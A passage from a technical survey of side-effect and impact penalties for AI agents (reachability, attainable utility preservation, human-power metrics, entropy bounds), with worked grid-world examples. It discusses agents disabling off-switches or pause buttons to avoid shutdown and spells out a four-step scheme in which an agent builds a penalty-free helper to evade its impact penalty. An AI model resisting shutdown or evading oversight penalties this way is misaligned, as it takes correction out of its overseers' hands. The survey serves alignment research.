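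Griffin and colleagues report that their penalties prevented side effects in a range of grid worlds and still let the agents finish their tasks. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a misspecified penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Returning the penalty when a difference from the baseline disappears is right for the door but wrong for the vase on the conveyor belt. If the baseline is inaction since the start, an agent that puts the vase back to break ends with no difference from the baseline and gets back the whole penalty. The factor $\gamma^T$ is also a problem because it shrinks the penalty in longer episodes. The same damage receives a penalty of 0.73 in a three-step episode and 0.12 in a twenty-step one. In a task that never ends, the total penalty shrinks to zero as long as distances are bounded, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

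### Can the agent get back?

Reachability measures replace the list of features with a question about the transition function. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability, separate from the one for rewards. If the agent is already at $y$, the value is 1, and if it can never get there, 0. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729. Without discounting, when $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever arriving.

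The simplest measure built from this is unreachability, the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; b_t) = 1 - R(s_t; b_t)$$

The undiscounted version penalises only what the agent can't undo. The discounted version also penalises reversible changes, so moving a chair that takes three steps to put back adds a penalty of 0.271. Researchers studying safe exploration had already used the reachability of the starting state as a constraint.

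Unreachability fails to penalize further damage after the first irreversible change. A robot that has broken one vase can't return to the baseline, so it already receives the maximum penalty of 1, and breaking a hundred more doesn't increase it.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state in the environment and average how much harder each has become to reach. This is relative reachability:

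$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

$|S|$ is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0, called truncation, makes the measure count only losses. A state that has become easier to reach adds 0, so it can't offset one that has become harder to reach.

In a room with only two possible states, a vase is either whole or broken. The agent can reach both states from the baseline, where the vase is whole. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only the broken-vase state. Without discounting, the reachability of the whole-vase state falls by 1 and that of the broken-vase state doesn't change, so the penalty is the average loss, $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$.

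Now let $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and suppose that breaking the vase takes one step. The reachability of the broken state is 0.9 from the baseline and 1 from the current state, a gain of 0.1. Truncation sets that gain to zero, so the penalty is still 1/2. A measure that counted gains as well as losses would give $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$.

Truncation matters more when the agent improves on the baseline. If the vase would have broken anyway and the agent saves it, the undiscounted penalty is 0 with truncation and 1/2 without. The untruncated measure therefore penalizes saving a vase as much as breaking one.

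A room with $n$ vases has $2^n$ states, and each broken vase halves the number the agent can still reach. After $k$ breakages the undiscounted penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$, so each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |

The relative reachability penalty rises with the damage, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but each broken vase adds half as much as the one before. If breaking the tenth vase would save the robot one point, the weight $\lambda$ has to be above 1,024 to prevent it. At a weight of 1,024, breaking the first vase adds 512 points to the penalty. In the storeroom with 200 glasses, the penalty would give a robot that had broken ten almost no reason to spare the rest.

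Empowerment, a related quantity, measures how much control the agent's actions give it over the future state. This is close to counting the reachable states, which would be simpler than tracking each one. But if the agent replaced the dish of sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the loss of the sushi. Relative reachability registers the loss because it compares the states one by one.

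### What it did in the grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in the box-pushing grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the shortest path to the goal leaves the box in a corner. They scored that path 0 and the safe detour 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did an agent with the unreachability penalty, whichever baseline it used. An agent with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline.

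Unreachability fails here because the safe push is also irreversible, strictly speaking. The agent can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Both pushes therefore get a penalty of 1. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more, because the agent can then never reach any state with the box elsewhere.

Krakovna and colleagues also ran Turner and colleagues' off-switch grid. The results below are for the baseline of inaction since the start.

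| Measure | Keeps the box out of the corner | Leaves the off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, any difference | Yes | Yes |

When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch, presumably because staying on leaves more states within reach than being shut down, and gains were not penalized. Penalizing any difference fixed that. But under this baseline, the agent with that penalty put the vase back on the belt, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that the penalty can interfere with changes people want.

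The agents learned reachability from experience. At first, the table listed every state as unreachable from every other. Each time an agent moved from $s$ to $s'$, it updated every pair of states that the move could connect, assuming the same move would always work. The table needs an entry for each pair, so its size grows with the square of the number of states, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding side effects in complex environments*. A room with thirty lamps, each on or off, has over a billion states and more than $10^{18}$ pairs.

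### Do all states matter equally?

The average in relative reachability gives every state the same weight, whether or not anyone cares about it. Suppose the vase room also has a floor that the robot can scratch permanently. There are now four states. Scratching the floor makes two of them unreachable, and so does breaking the vase, so each receives a penalty of 1/2. Worse, once the floor is scratched, breaking the vase adds only 1/4.

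Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight $w_s$, which the agent could learn from human feedback. Good weights would be hard to get this way, because most people would put nearly all the weight on the state they like best, with the vase whole and the floor unmarked. If that state has a weight of 0.9, the penalty for a scratch is at least 0.9, since the robot can never return to that state after scratching the floor. To penalize a scratch lightly and a broken vase heavily, the weight has to go to the state with a whole vase and a scratched floor. People would therefore have to weight states by how much they want to keep them available after something else has gone wrong, rather than by how much they like them.

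Some effects don't make any state unreachable. A robot that plays loud music all night and stops at dawn may have left every state within reach. Krakovna acknowledged in a Future of Life Institute post (2018) that people might care about some effects even if they don't reduce future options. Discounted reachability would not help much with the music, since switching it off takes one step. Discounted reachability also counts only the time needed to reach a state, so a state can count as close even if getting there would mean a large loss of reward.

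Reachability also depends on what the agent could do rather than what it will do. An agent that can mend a vase perfectly receives little or no penalty for breaking one, even if it never does the repair. Naiff and Goel expect this problem to get worse with more capable systems, because a powerful enough agent can make drastic changes while keeping its own options open.

### When no state ever comes back

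Outside a grid world, the exact same state is unlikely to recur. TurnTrout objected in 2018 that, because of entropy, even an agent with unlimited computing power and a perfect simulator might never return the universe to an earlier configuration. Chaotic drift, as in the weather, makes a return even less likely.

If every action puts the world on a path that never meets the baseline again, neither reachability measure is useful. Unreachability is always 1. Relative reachability compares two sets of future states with no overlap, so it counts everything reachable from the baseline as lost, whether the robot has broken a vase or only moved its arm. With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty, any other action incurs a large one, and the penalty hardly distinguishes a careful action from a destructive one.

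For the real world, Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing reachability over a set of representative states, not over every literal state. All the arrangements of air molecules in which the vase is whole could count as one state, which brings us back to the two-state room and its penalty of 1/2.

But someone has to choose the groups. If the designer groups rooms by whether they contain a kilogram of glass, breaking the vase leaves the room in the same group and doesn't count as a change. The limits of the agent's senses provide one grouping automatically, since an agent that can't perceive air molecules can't tell their arrangements apart. But the agent may also be unable to perceive a poisonous gas, in which case this grouping would miss its release. A grouping that works today can also fail once the agent describes the world differently, as happened with the whitelist and the tiled floor.

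Naiff and Goel therefore agree with Krakovna that a useful measure can't be free of human values. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thinks it is hard for a measure to be useful, free of human values, and able to rule out every catastrophic plan. *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on the problem, is more hopeful. It suggests that even if the intended notion of low impact is somewhat subtle, its core might still be much simpler than that of "avoid bad impacts".

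An impact measure must specify how changes in each feature count, as well as which features matter. In slides on their paper, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of a chemical process, where a better reaction path changes both the amount of waste and the rate of production. A neutral measure discourages the agent from reducing waste or raising production too far, so the agent chooses a worse process than it could have found.

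Krakovna was unsure whether building values into a measure would be easier than teaching them to the agent directly. Naiff and Goel give reasons to think it would be. The measure only has to be accurate for small changes, provided that large ones reliably score high, and overestimating an impact usually makes the system less useful rather than less safe. Rough proxies are often good enough, because a change as big as the moon disappearing would affect many things people care about, even if nobody cared about the moon itself. People also agree more about whether a change is big than about whether it is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a large impact.

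When people disagree about how large a change is, Naiff and Goel suggest taking the higher figure, $d_{A,B} = \max(d_A, d_B)$ for two people $A$ and $B$. This is cautious and probably workable for two people in one room. It might not work for a whole city, since almost any change is large to somebody, and the robot could end up unable to move the box.

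## Measuring change in what can still be achieved

Relative reachability counts every state that has become harder to reach, including states nobody would ever want. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead uses a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the designer supplies and the agent never has to pursue. AUP penalizes the agent when an action changes how well it could pursue those goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) for designers who expect to get the reward wrong and correct it later. Those designers can't say in advance what the corrected goal will be, but an agent that can still do well at many goals can probably still do well at that one.

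### The penalty

For each auxiliary goal $R_i$, the agent learns a function $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the total reward it could collect for that goal if it took action $a$ now and pursued the goal as well as possible afterwards. The penalty adds up the differences between the action and the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

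Rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles the penalty, although the goals are the same as before. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total the agent could achieve after a no-op, which works as long as that total is positive:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

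The division doesn't put different goals on a common scale, so a goal with rewards ten times larger than the rest would still dominate the sum.

Suppose the robot with the box stands next to the vase, with some flowers in reach. One auxiliary goal gives 1 point, once, for putting the flowers in the vase. The other gives 1 point, once, for reaching the lamp by the door, and doesn't involve the vase. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal that takes $n$ steps, counting the current one, has a value of $0.9^n$. If the current step is a no-op, the robot needs two steps in total to put the flowers in the vase, and three to reach the lamp by the quickest route, which goes over the vase.

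| Action | Flowers | Lamp | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Step aside | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.154 | 0.10 |
| Step onto the vase | 0 | 0.81 | 0.891 | 0.58 |

Most of the penalty for breaking the vase comes from the flowers, which the robot can no longer arrange. The lamp adds 0.081, even though the robot is now closer to it, because the formula counts gains as well as losses. Stepping aside is also penalized, since every move changes how long each goal would take. A higher discount factor nearly removes this penalty for movement. At 0.996, the value in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the last column becomes 0.004 for stepping aside and 0.50 for breaking the vase.

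The designer doesn't have to specify what to protect, such as flowers. In the experiments, each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so none of them described a side effect. In a grid where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, five such goals were enough to prevent it. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the fact that agents better able to achieve one goal tend to be better able to achieve others. Damage that makes many states unreachable lowers the best attainable result for most goals, including random ones.

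AUP also avoids relative reachability's table of state pairs. An AUP agent keeps one table of states and actions for each goal and updates all the tables from the same experience. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same sum of absolute differences to ratings by a group of overseers instead of Q-values.

### Why gains count too

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, because people must be able to correct the agent and the agent must then be able to pursue the corrected goal. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown raises its Q-values for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage avoiding shutdown, and relative reachability, which has such a penalty, did not discourage it in the off-switch grid.

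The same reasoning applies to power more generally. Money, access and computing capacity help with most goals, so an agent that acquires them raises many Q-values at once and receives a large penalty, whatever their intended use. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the method.

However, the penalty doesn't distinguish an off-switch from an ordinary obstacle. A robot that clears a jammed door gains abilities much as it would by disabling its off-switch, and its owner may want the door cleared.

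The penalty can also be small when the agent gains power gradually. Suppose that, for every auxiliary goal, the best plan starts with a hundred-step takeover of the building. Each step of the takeover brings all the later rewards one step closer than a no-op would. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the scaled penalty is about 0.004 per step, or 0.4 for the whole takeover, which is less than the 0.50 for breaking the vase. The penalty stays small because Q-values measure what the agent could do if it tried, so they already included the takeover before it began. Inaction rollouts don't help, because a few no-ops only postpone the takeover. The off-switch case is different because doing nothing removes the agent's options for good.

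Raising the weight too far stops the agent from finishing its task. Finishing ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Every Q-value drops to zero, the penalty equals the scale, and a task with a reward of 1 gives a net reward of $1 - \lambda$. Above a weight of 1, the agent therefore never finishes. This is why the version without rollouts, which left the off-switch alone only at weights above 1, completed no tasks at those weights.

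### Results in five grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with a different side effect to avoid. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or block a pallet. It earned 1 point for completing its task. It lost 2 points for the side effect, but on a score it couldn't see. The default settings were thirty random auxiliary goals, a weight of 0.67 and 6,000 training episodes. A "yes" in the table means the agent achieved the best available outcome. In the off-switch grid, that means leaving the task unfinished, because the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch.

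| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction since the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
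| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Relative reachability did worse than the full version of AUP, but it also used a different baseline and counted only losses. The AUP variants with those same choices failed in the same grids. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. The table therefore supports using the stepwise baseline and absolute differences more than it supports counting goals instead of states. A practical advantage of counting goals is that a designer could choose a few relevant ones, such as handling vases or keeping the floor clean.

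### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar measure in their 2020 paper by asking why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. If it has broken the vase, it can't later put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for possible future tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

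Here $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state $s$, and $\beta$ is the weight. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has just ended. Otherwise it is $1-\gamma$, the assumed chance that the current task ends at each step.

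Suppose the robot has reached the door and two future tasks are equally likely. The flower task would take four steps and the lamp task one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is $\beta(0.656 + 0.9)/2 = 0.78\beta$ if the vase is whole and $0.45\beta$ if it is broken.

This version gives the agent a reason to interfere in the sushi restaurant, because no task involving the dish will be possible once the customer has eaten it. The agent also has a reason to gain abilities, since it earns more reward when it can do more tasks.

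Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive to interfere with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They imagine a reference agent that has followed this policy since the start and is now in state $s'$. When a future task begins, both agents set off for the goal, and the real agent gets the reward only once both have arrived:

$$V_i^*(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

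The reference agent let the customer eat the dish, so it can never complete a task that needs the dish, and the real agent earns nothing for that task whether or not it saves the dish. More generally, the later of the two agents' arrivals can't come before the reference agent's. Therefore, if there are no chance events, no policy can earn more future-task reward than the baseline policy, and the agent gains nothing by interfering.

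In this deterministic case, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with losses only. The agent loses reward for becoming slower than the reference agent and gains nothing for becoming faster. The method therefore doesn't discourage the pursuit of power, and an agent can acquire more without penalty when power helps with its current task.

In the experiments, the agent without a baseline policy took the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. Both avoided breaking a vase, wedging a box in a corner, and trapping boxes in a puzzle where collecting coins was itself irreversible. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state trapped the boxes, as the failure of unreachability in the box grid would suggest. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins, but a neural network that estimated the rewards reduced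 side effects in that setting from 3 per episode to about 1.

### Acting before the goal is known

Both methods keep options open, and Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe a situation in which that is the right thing to do. A person knows the true reward function $R$, and the agent knows only the probabilities of the different possibilities. At some random time $t$ the person reveals $R$, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. Until then the agent can't learn anything about it. Its expected total reward is

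$$\mathbb{E}_{t,R}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i) + \gamma^t V_R^*(s_t)\right],$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible reward functions and $V_R^*(s_t)$ is the most the agent can still achieve for $R$ from the state it has reached. The agent has to balance doing well on average now against being able to do well later. A restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before its first customer arrives faces the same choice.

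If the chance of learning the goal is the same at every step, $p$, the best policy before the reveal maximises a reward that looks like an impact penalty:

$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[ V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V_R^*(s_i) \right]$$

Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state after $i$ steps of inaction, averaged over chance events, and the discount factor becomes $(1-p)\gamma$. The weight $\lambda$ is no longer arbitrary, because it depends on the chance that a correction arrives at each step. It is about 0.11 if that chance is 10% and 1 if it is 50%, so a designer who expects to correct the agent soon should make it more cautious.

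This result supports preserving abilities in general but not AUP's exact formula. It has no absolute values, so the agent does better by gaining abilities, which AUP penalises. The inaction term depends only on elapsed time, which the agent can't influence, so removing it would leave the best policy unchanged. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution, and that choosing a baseline is still "more of an art than a science".

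The argument also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the person reveals the goal. A real agent might block a correction to keep pursuing its present goal, or move so far away that nobody can reach it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that it may then be a bad idea for the agent to maximise its own power. AUP's penalty on gains addresses this danger, which the model leaves out.

The researchers tested AUP by scoring agents as if a correction arrived after ten steps. Each score combined the reward from those ten steps with the best result attainable afterwards. Over 1,000 random true goals, AUP beat an agent with no penalty 78% of the time in the crate grid but only 49% in the grid with the person. The researchers don't know why the second result was so much weaker. When the true goal included a penalty for the side effect, AUP led by 472 and 495 points in the two grids. When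 the true goal was the exact opposite, it trailed by 2 and 20. AUP therefore protected against the mistakes it was designed for and lost little when the goal was reversed, but with random goals in the second grid it won only about half the time.

### A helper with no penalty

AUP measures the abilities of one agent, and Stuart Armstrong argues that this leaves a way around it. In *Appendix*, a post about how a subagent could get powerful, he writes that an agent can often build a second agent, which can then take over the world, both without triggering the penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the box robot could do this in four steps.

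1. The robot builds a helper that has the same task and no impact penalty. An obedient helper would also fetch flowers and light lamps, so the robot's Q-values would rise and it would receive a penalty.
2. To prevent this, the robot designs the helper to keep the robot's abilities where a no-op would have left them. If the helper's presence would get the robot to the lamp one step sooner, the helper blocks its way for one step. The Q-values stay at 0.81 and 0.729, and the penalty is close to zero.
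3. From the next step on, the helper exists whether the robot acts or not. The stepwise baseline compares the robot's next action with a no-op in a world that already contains the helper, so the helper's actions don't add to the penalty.
4. The robot stands still, which never incurs a penalty, and collects the reward for whatever the helper delivers.

If a second agent couldn't help with the auxiliary goals, the robot could skip the balancing and build a copy of itself without the penalty.

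The balancing restricts the helper more than it seems to, but the helper only has to keep things available to the robot. It can't break the only vase if the robot needs it for an auxiliary goal and the rollouts are long enough to include the breakage. More varied goals would force it to keep more of the world intact. But it could still break every vase in the building except one beside the robot, or lock everyone else out.

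Another reply is that building the helper may change the Q-values a great deal. An agent that can build helpers would pursue almost any goal by building a helper suited to it, and parts used in a delivery helper are no longer available for a flower-arranging helper. This reply works only if parts are scarce, so it doesn't apply to a software agent that can start copies of itself without such a limit.

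The designer could also change the baseline. If the baseline is inaction since the start of the episode, the comparison is always with a world that has no helper, so the agent has to keep up the balancing for the whole episode. But this baseline also restores the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt. A ban on helpers would need a definition that covers programs, machines and people the agent has hired or persuaded. All these replies make the scheme harder but don't rule it out, because a measure of the agent's abilities contains no direct information about anyone else's.

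### Whose abilities should count?

Even without a helper, an agent's own abilities can be a poor guide to what people can do. Suppose a workshop has only one key and the agent leaves with it. The agent can still do everything it could do before, but nobody else can get in.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward the agent for how well others can do after it has finished. If its last action $a$ takes it from $s$ to $s'$, its reward for that step is

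$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, each $V$ gives the future reward that somebody might collect from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability of that $V$. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other people's, respectively. A variant replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off.

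Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with a single key. In one experiment, both worked at the same time, and the first agent received a share $\alpha_2$ of the second's reward.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
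| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight to the second, it left with the key. Returning the key lowered its own score by 1 point and spared the second agent a loss of 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first agent to the second without raising their total.

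Giving more weight to others' interests isn't always better. In another example, the agent put so much weight on one neighbour's garden that it gave up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent had to take a longer route. Someone has to set the coefficients, and different people's rewards have no common scale. The method also needs probabilities for what others want, and Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain them.

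Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid guessing what people want by counting everything they might want. A goal $g$ is a set of states that a person $h$ might wish to bring about, and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would succeed from state $s$. The person's power, in bits, is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

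Suppose the vase's owner can leave it empty, fill it or break it, and can leave the lamp on or off. That makes six possible outcomes, or about 2.6 bits. If the robot breaks the vase, the owner can only choose whether the lamp is on or off, which leaves 1 bit. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 favours reliable options. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives 0 bits because the owner can achieve each result only with probability 1/2.

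The probabilities allow for human error. An agent that offered thousands of options could reduce a person's power, because the person would often choose the wrong one. The formula that combines different people's power protects people who have little of it. Taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers the combined total by more than the agent could make up by giving any amount of power to one other person who already has such a choice.

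The whole objective of Heitzig and Potham's agent is to increase human power, instead of to earn a task reward minus a penalty. It chooses somewhat randomly rather than always taking the best action. In a small grid, a person stood behind a locked door and the agent didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. AUP would have counted the same unlocking as a change to limit. The five runs show that the agent can learn this behaviour in one grid, but they aren't evidence that it would be safe around real people.

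If a helper locked everyone else out, this measure would fall just as it would if the agent had done so itself, provided the agent's world model predicted the lockout. But an agent that increases human power also has a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham expect such an agent to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help, unless they were very unlikely to press the button. If the agent considered itself very useful to people, it might disable the pause button too. AUP penalises an agent for escaping shutdown because it counts the agent's own gain.

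## Bounding the largest change an agent could cause

While AUP limits changes in an agent's abilities, a worst-case criterion limits the largest change the agent could cause from the state that a plan puts it in:

$$M(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[m(s_{t+1}, s_{t+2}, \dots) \mid s_t = s\right] \le B,$$

where $m$ assigns a number to each possible future trajectory and $B$ is the bound. An agent with a world model can compute $M$ in the same way as the value of a task, with damage in place of reward.

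If the world model is right, the bound holds even for a faulty agent, but only on average. A low average doesn't rule out rare disasters, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking 100,000 glasses averages out to only 100 broken glasses. To account for such disasters, a designer can set $m$ to 1 if one happens and 0 otherwise. $M$ is then the highest probability of disaster the agent could cause.

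The criterion also needs a limit on time or access. Suppose $m$ counts the moved box and every broken glass. If the storeroom with its 200 glasses is unlocked and the robot has all day, $M$ is 201 from every square of the building, because the robot could always walk there. A bound of 50 would then rule out every route, and even standing still. If the robot switches off after ten seconds, only the squares near the storeroom have a high $M$, so the criterion rules out some routes and allows others.

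A maximum over all policies is very pessimistic because it includes behaviour that no realistic fault would produce. Heitzig and Potham suggest a milder version, in which their agent would plan as if it had a small chance of becoming one that acts at random, or even one that minimises human power. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* restricts the search to what a given language-model agent might plausibly do. It searches all trajectories within a set budget, because a few sampled runs can miss unlikely but irreversible actions.

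### Disorder in place of damage

Someone still has to supply $m$, and $m$ can count broken glasses only if the designer thought of glasses. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* hypothesises that some safety criteria can work almost independently of human values, and gives the agent's capacity to alter the world drastically as an example. Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver propose one such criterion, disordering potential, in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They define it as the largest entropy the agent could give to the future trajectory.

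Entropy measures unpredictability. Each possible outcome with probability $q$ adds $-q \log q$ to the total, so the entropy is 0 when one outcome is guaranteed and $\log 4$, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms, when four outcomes are equally likely.

The calculation runs backwards from the final states, where nothing more can happen and $H = 0$. Write $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The entropy that follows from taking $a$ is the unpredictability of the next state plus whatever the agent could still add from there:

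$$H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[-\log T(s' \mid s,a) + H(s')\right]$$

The agent can also randomise its choice. If it takes each action with probability $p_a$, the total is

$$\sum_a p_a\left[H(s,a) - \log p_a\right].$$

To maximise this while the probabilities add up to 1, set the derivative for every action equal to the same constant. This gives $H(s,a) - \log p_a - 1 = \text{constant}$, so $p_a$ is proportional to $\exp H(s,a)$. Dividing by the sum $Z = \sum_a \exp H(s,a)$ turns these into probabilities. The bracket then equals $\log Z$ for every action, so the maximum is

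$$H(s) = \log \sum_a \exp H(s,a).$$

One backward pass gives the value for every state. It requires a finite world model with known probabilities, in which no state can recur.

Suppose a robot can put a box down, with a certain outcome, or release a toy car that rolls into one of four corners with equal probability. Either action ends the episode. Putting the box down has an $H(s,a)$ of 0 and releasing the car has $\log 4$, so

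$$H(s) = \log(e^0 + e^{\log 4}) = \log(1 + 4) = \log 5 \approx 1.61.$$

The most disordering policy releases the car four times in five, which makes all five outcomes equally likely.

If we replace the toy car with a button that is certain to burn down the building, both actions have an entropy of 0, and $H(s)$ falls to $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The robot next to the button therefore scores as safer than the robot next to the toy. This happens because entropy measures disorder rather than harm, and the fire is perfectly predictable.

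The fire also prevents any later disorder, so an agent that prefers low values would favor it. If the alternative to the button leads with certainty to the room with the toy car, where the potential is $\log 5$, an agent that always takes the lower value would press the button. The softmin choice that Dima and colleagues recommend helps only a little. With weights of $\exp(-H)$ and no other criterion, the agent would still press the button five times in six. Other criteria, or the task itself, have to rule out the fire.

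The recursion has two further weaknesses, which we derived ourselves rather than took from the paper. First, a finer description of the world raises the value. Suppose the world model also records which of eight squares the dust lands on when the robot puts the box down. That action now has an entropy of $\log 8$, and $H(s)$ rises from $\log 5$ to $\log(8+4) = \log 12$, about 2.48. Putting down the box now counts as more "disordering" than releasing the car, though the robot can do nothing it couldn't do before.

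If noise of this kind added the same amount to every action, comparisons between actions would not change. *Comment* (2013), a reply to a proposal about "causal entropic forces", makes the related point that in a discrete-time system driven by noise that doesn't depend on the state, the entropy of future paths is the same from every starting state, so it can't show which states offer more influence. In a real building, the noise varies from place to place, so a draughty room would look more dangerous than a still one.

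The second weakness is that the recursion counts the agent's choice of action as well as what happens in the world. If two switches turn on the same lamp and both always work, the future states are certain and their entropy is 0. But the formula gives $\log(1 + 1) = \log 2$, because an observer couldn't predict which switch the agent would press. With a hundred such switches it gives about 4.61, far more than for the toy car.

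The definition in words refers only to the trajectory of states, but the recursion gives the joint entropy of states and actions, which can exceed the entropy of the states but never fall below it. This makes the recursion a conservative upper bound on disorder, but when used to compare plans, it favours rooms with fewer redundant controls.

One fix is to use the entropy of the states alone. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) does this, and it also checked experimentally that this entropy tracks predictability. An observer who knew the agent's task and the transition probabilities guessed each next state by asking yes-or-no questions. As the tasks restricted the agent's path more, the maximum entropy fell and the observer needed fewer questions on average. But when different actions can lead to the same state, the simple log-sum formula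 no longer applies, and finding the maximum generally requires a numerical search at each state.

### Influence instead of disorder

Empowerment removes both chance and duplicate actions from the count. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. If the agent can observe the whole state, the one-step version is

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[H(S') - H(S' \mid A)\right].$$

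The first term is the entropy of the next state. The second is the entropy that remains once the action is known, which is due to chance and not to the agent. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states that an agent that can reliably bring about any of $N$ distinguishable states has an empowerment of $\log_2 N$ bits. Without noise, empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach at the chosen time.

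The table compares the measures for one step, with natural logarithms throughout.

| Available actions | Disordering potential | Empowerment | Reachable next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, or toy car with four outcomes | 1.61 | 0.69 | 5 |
| Box, or certain fire | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2 |
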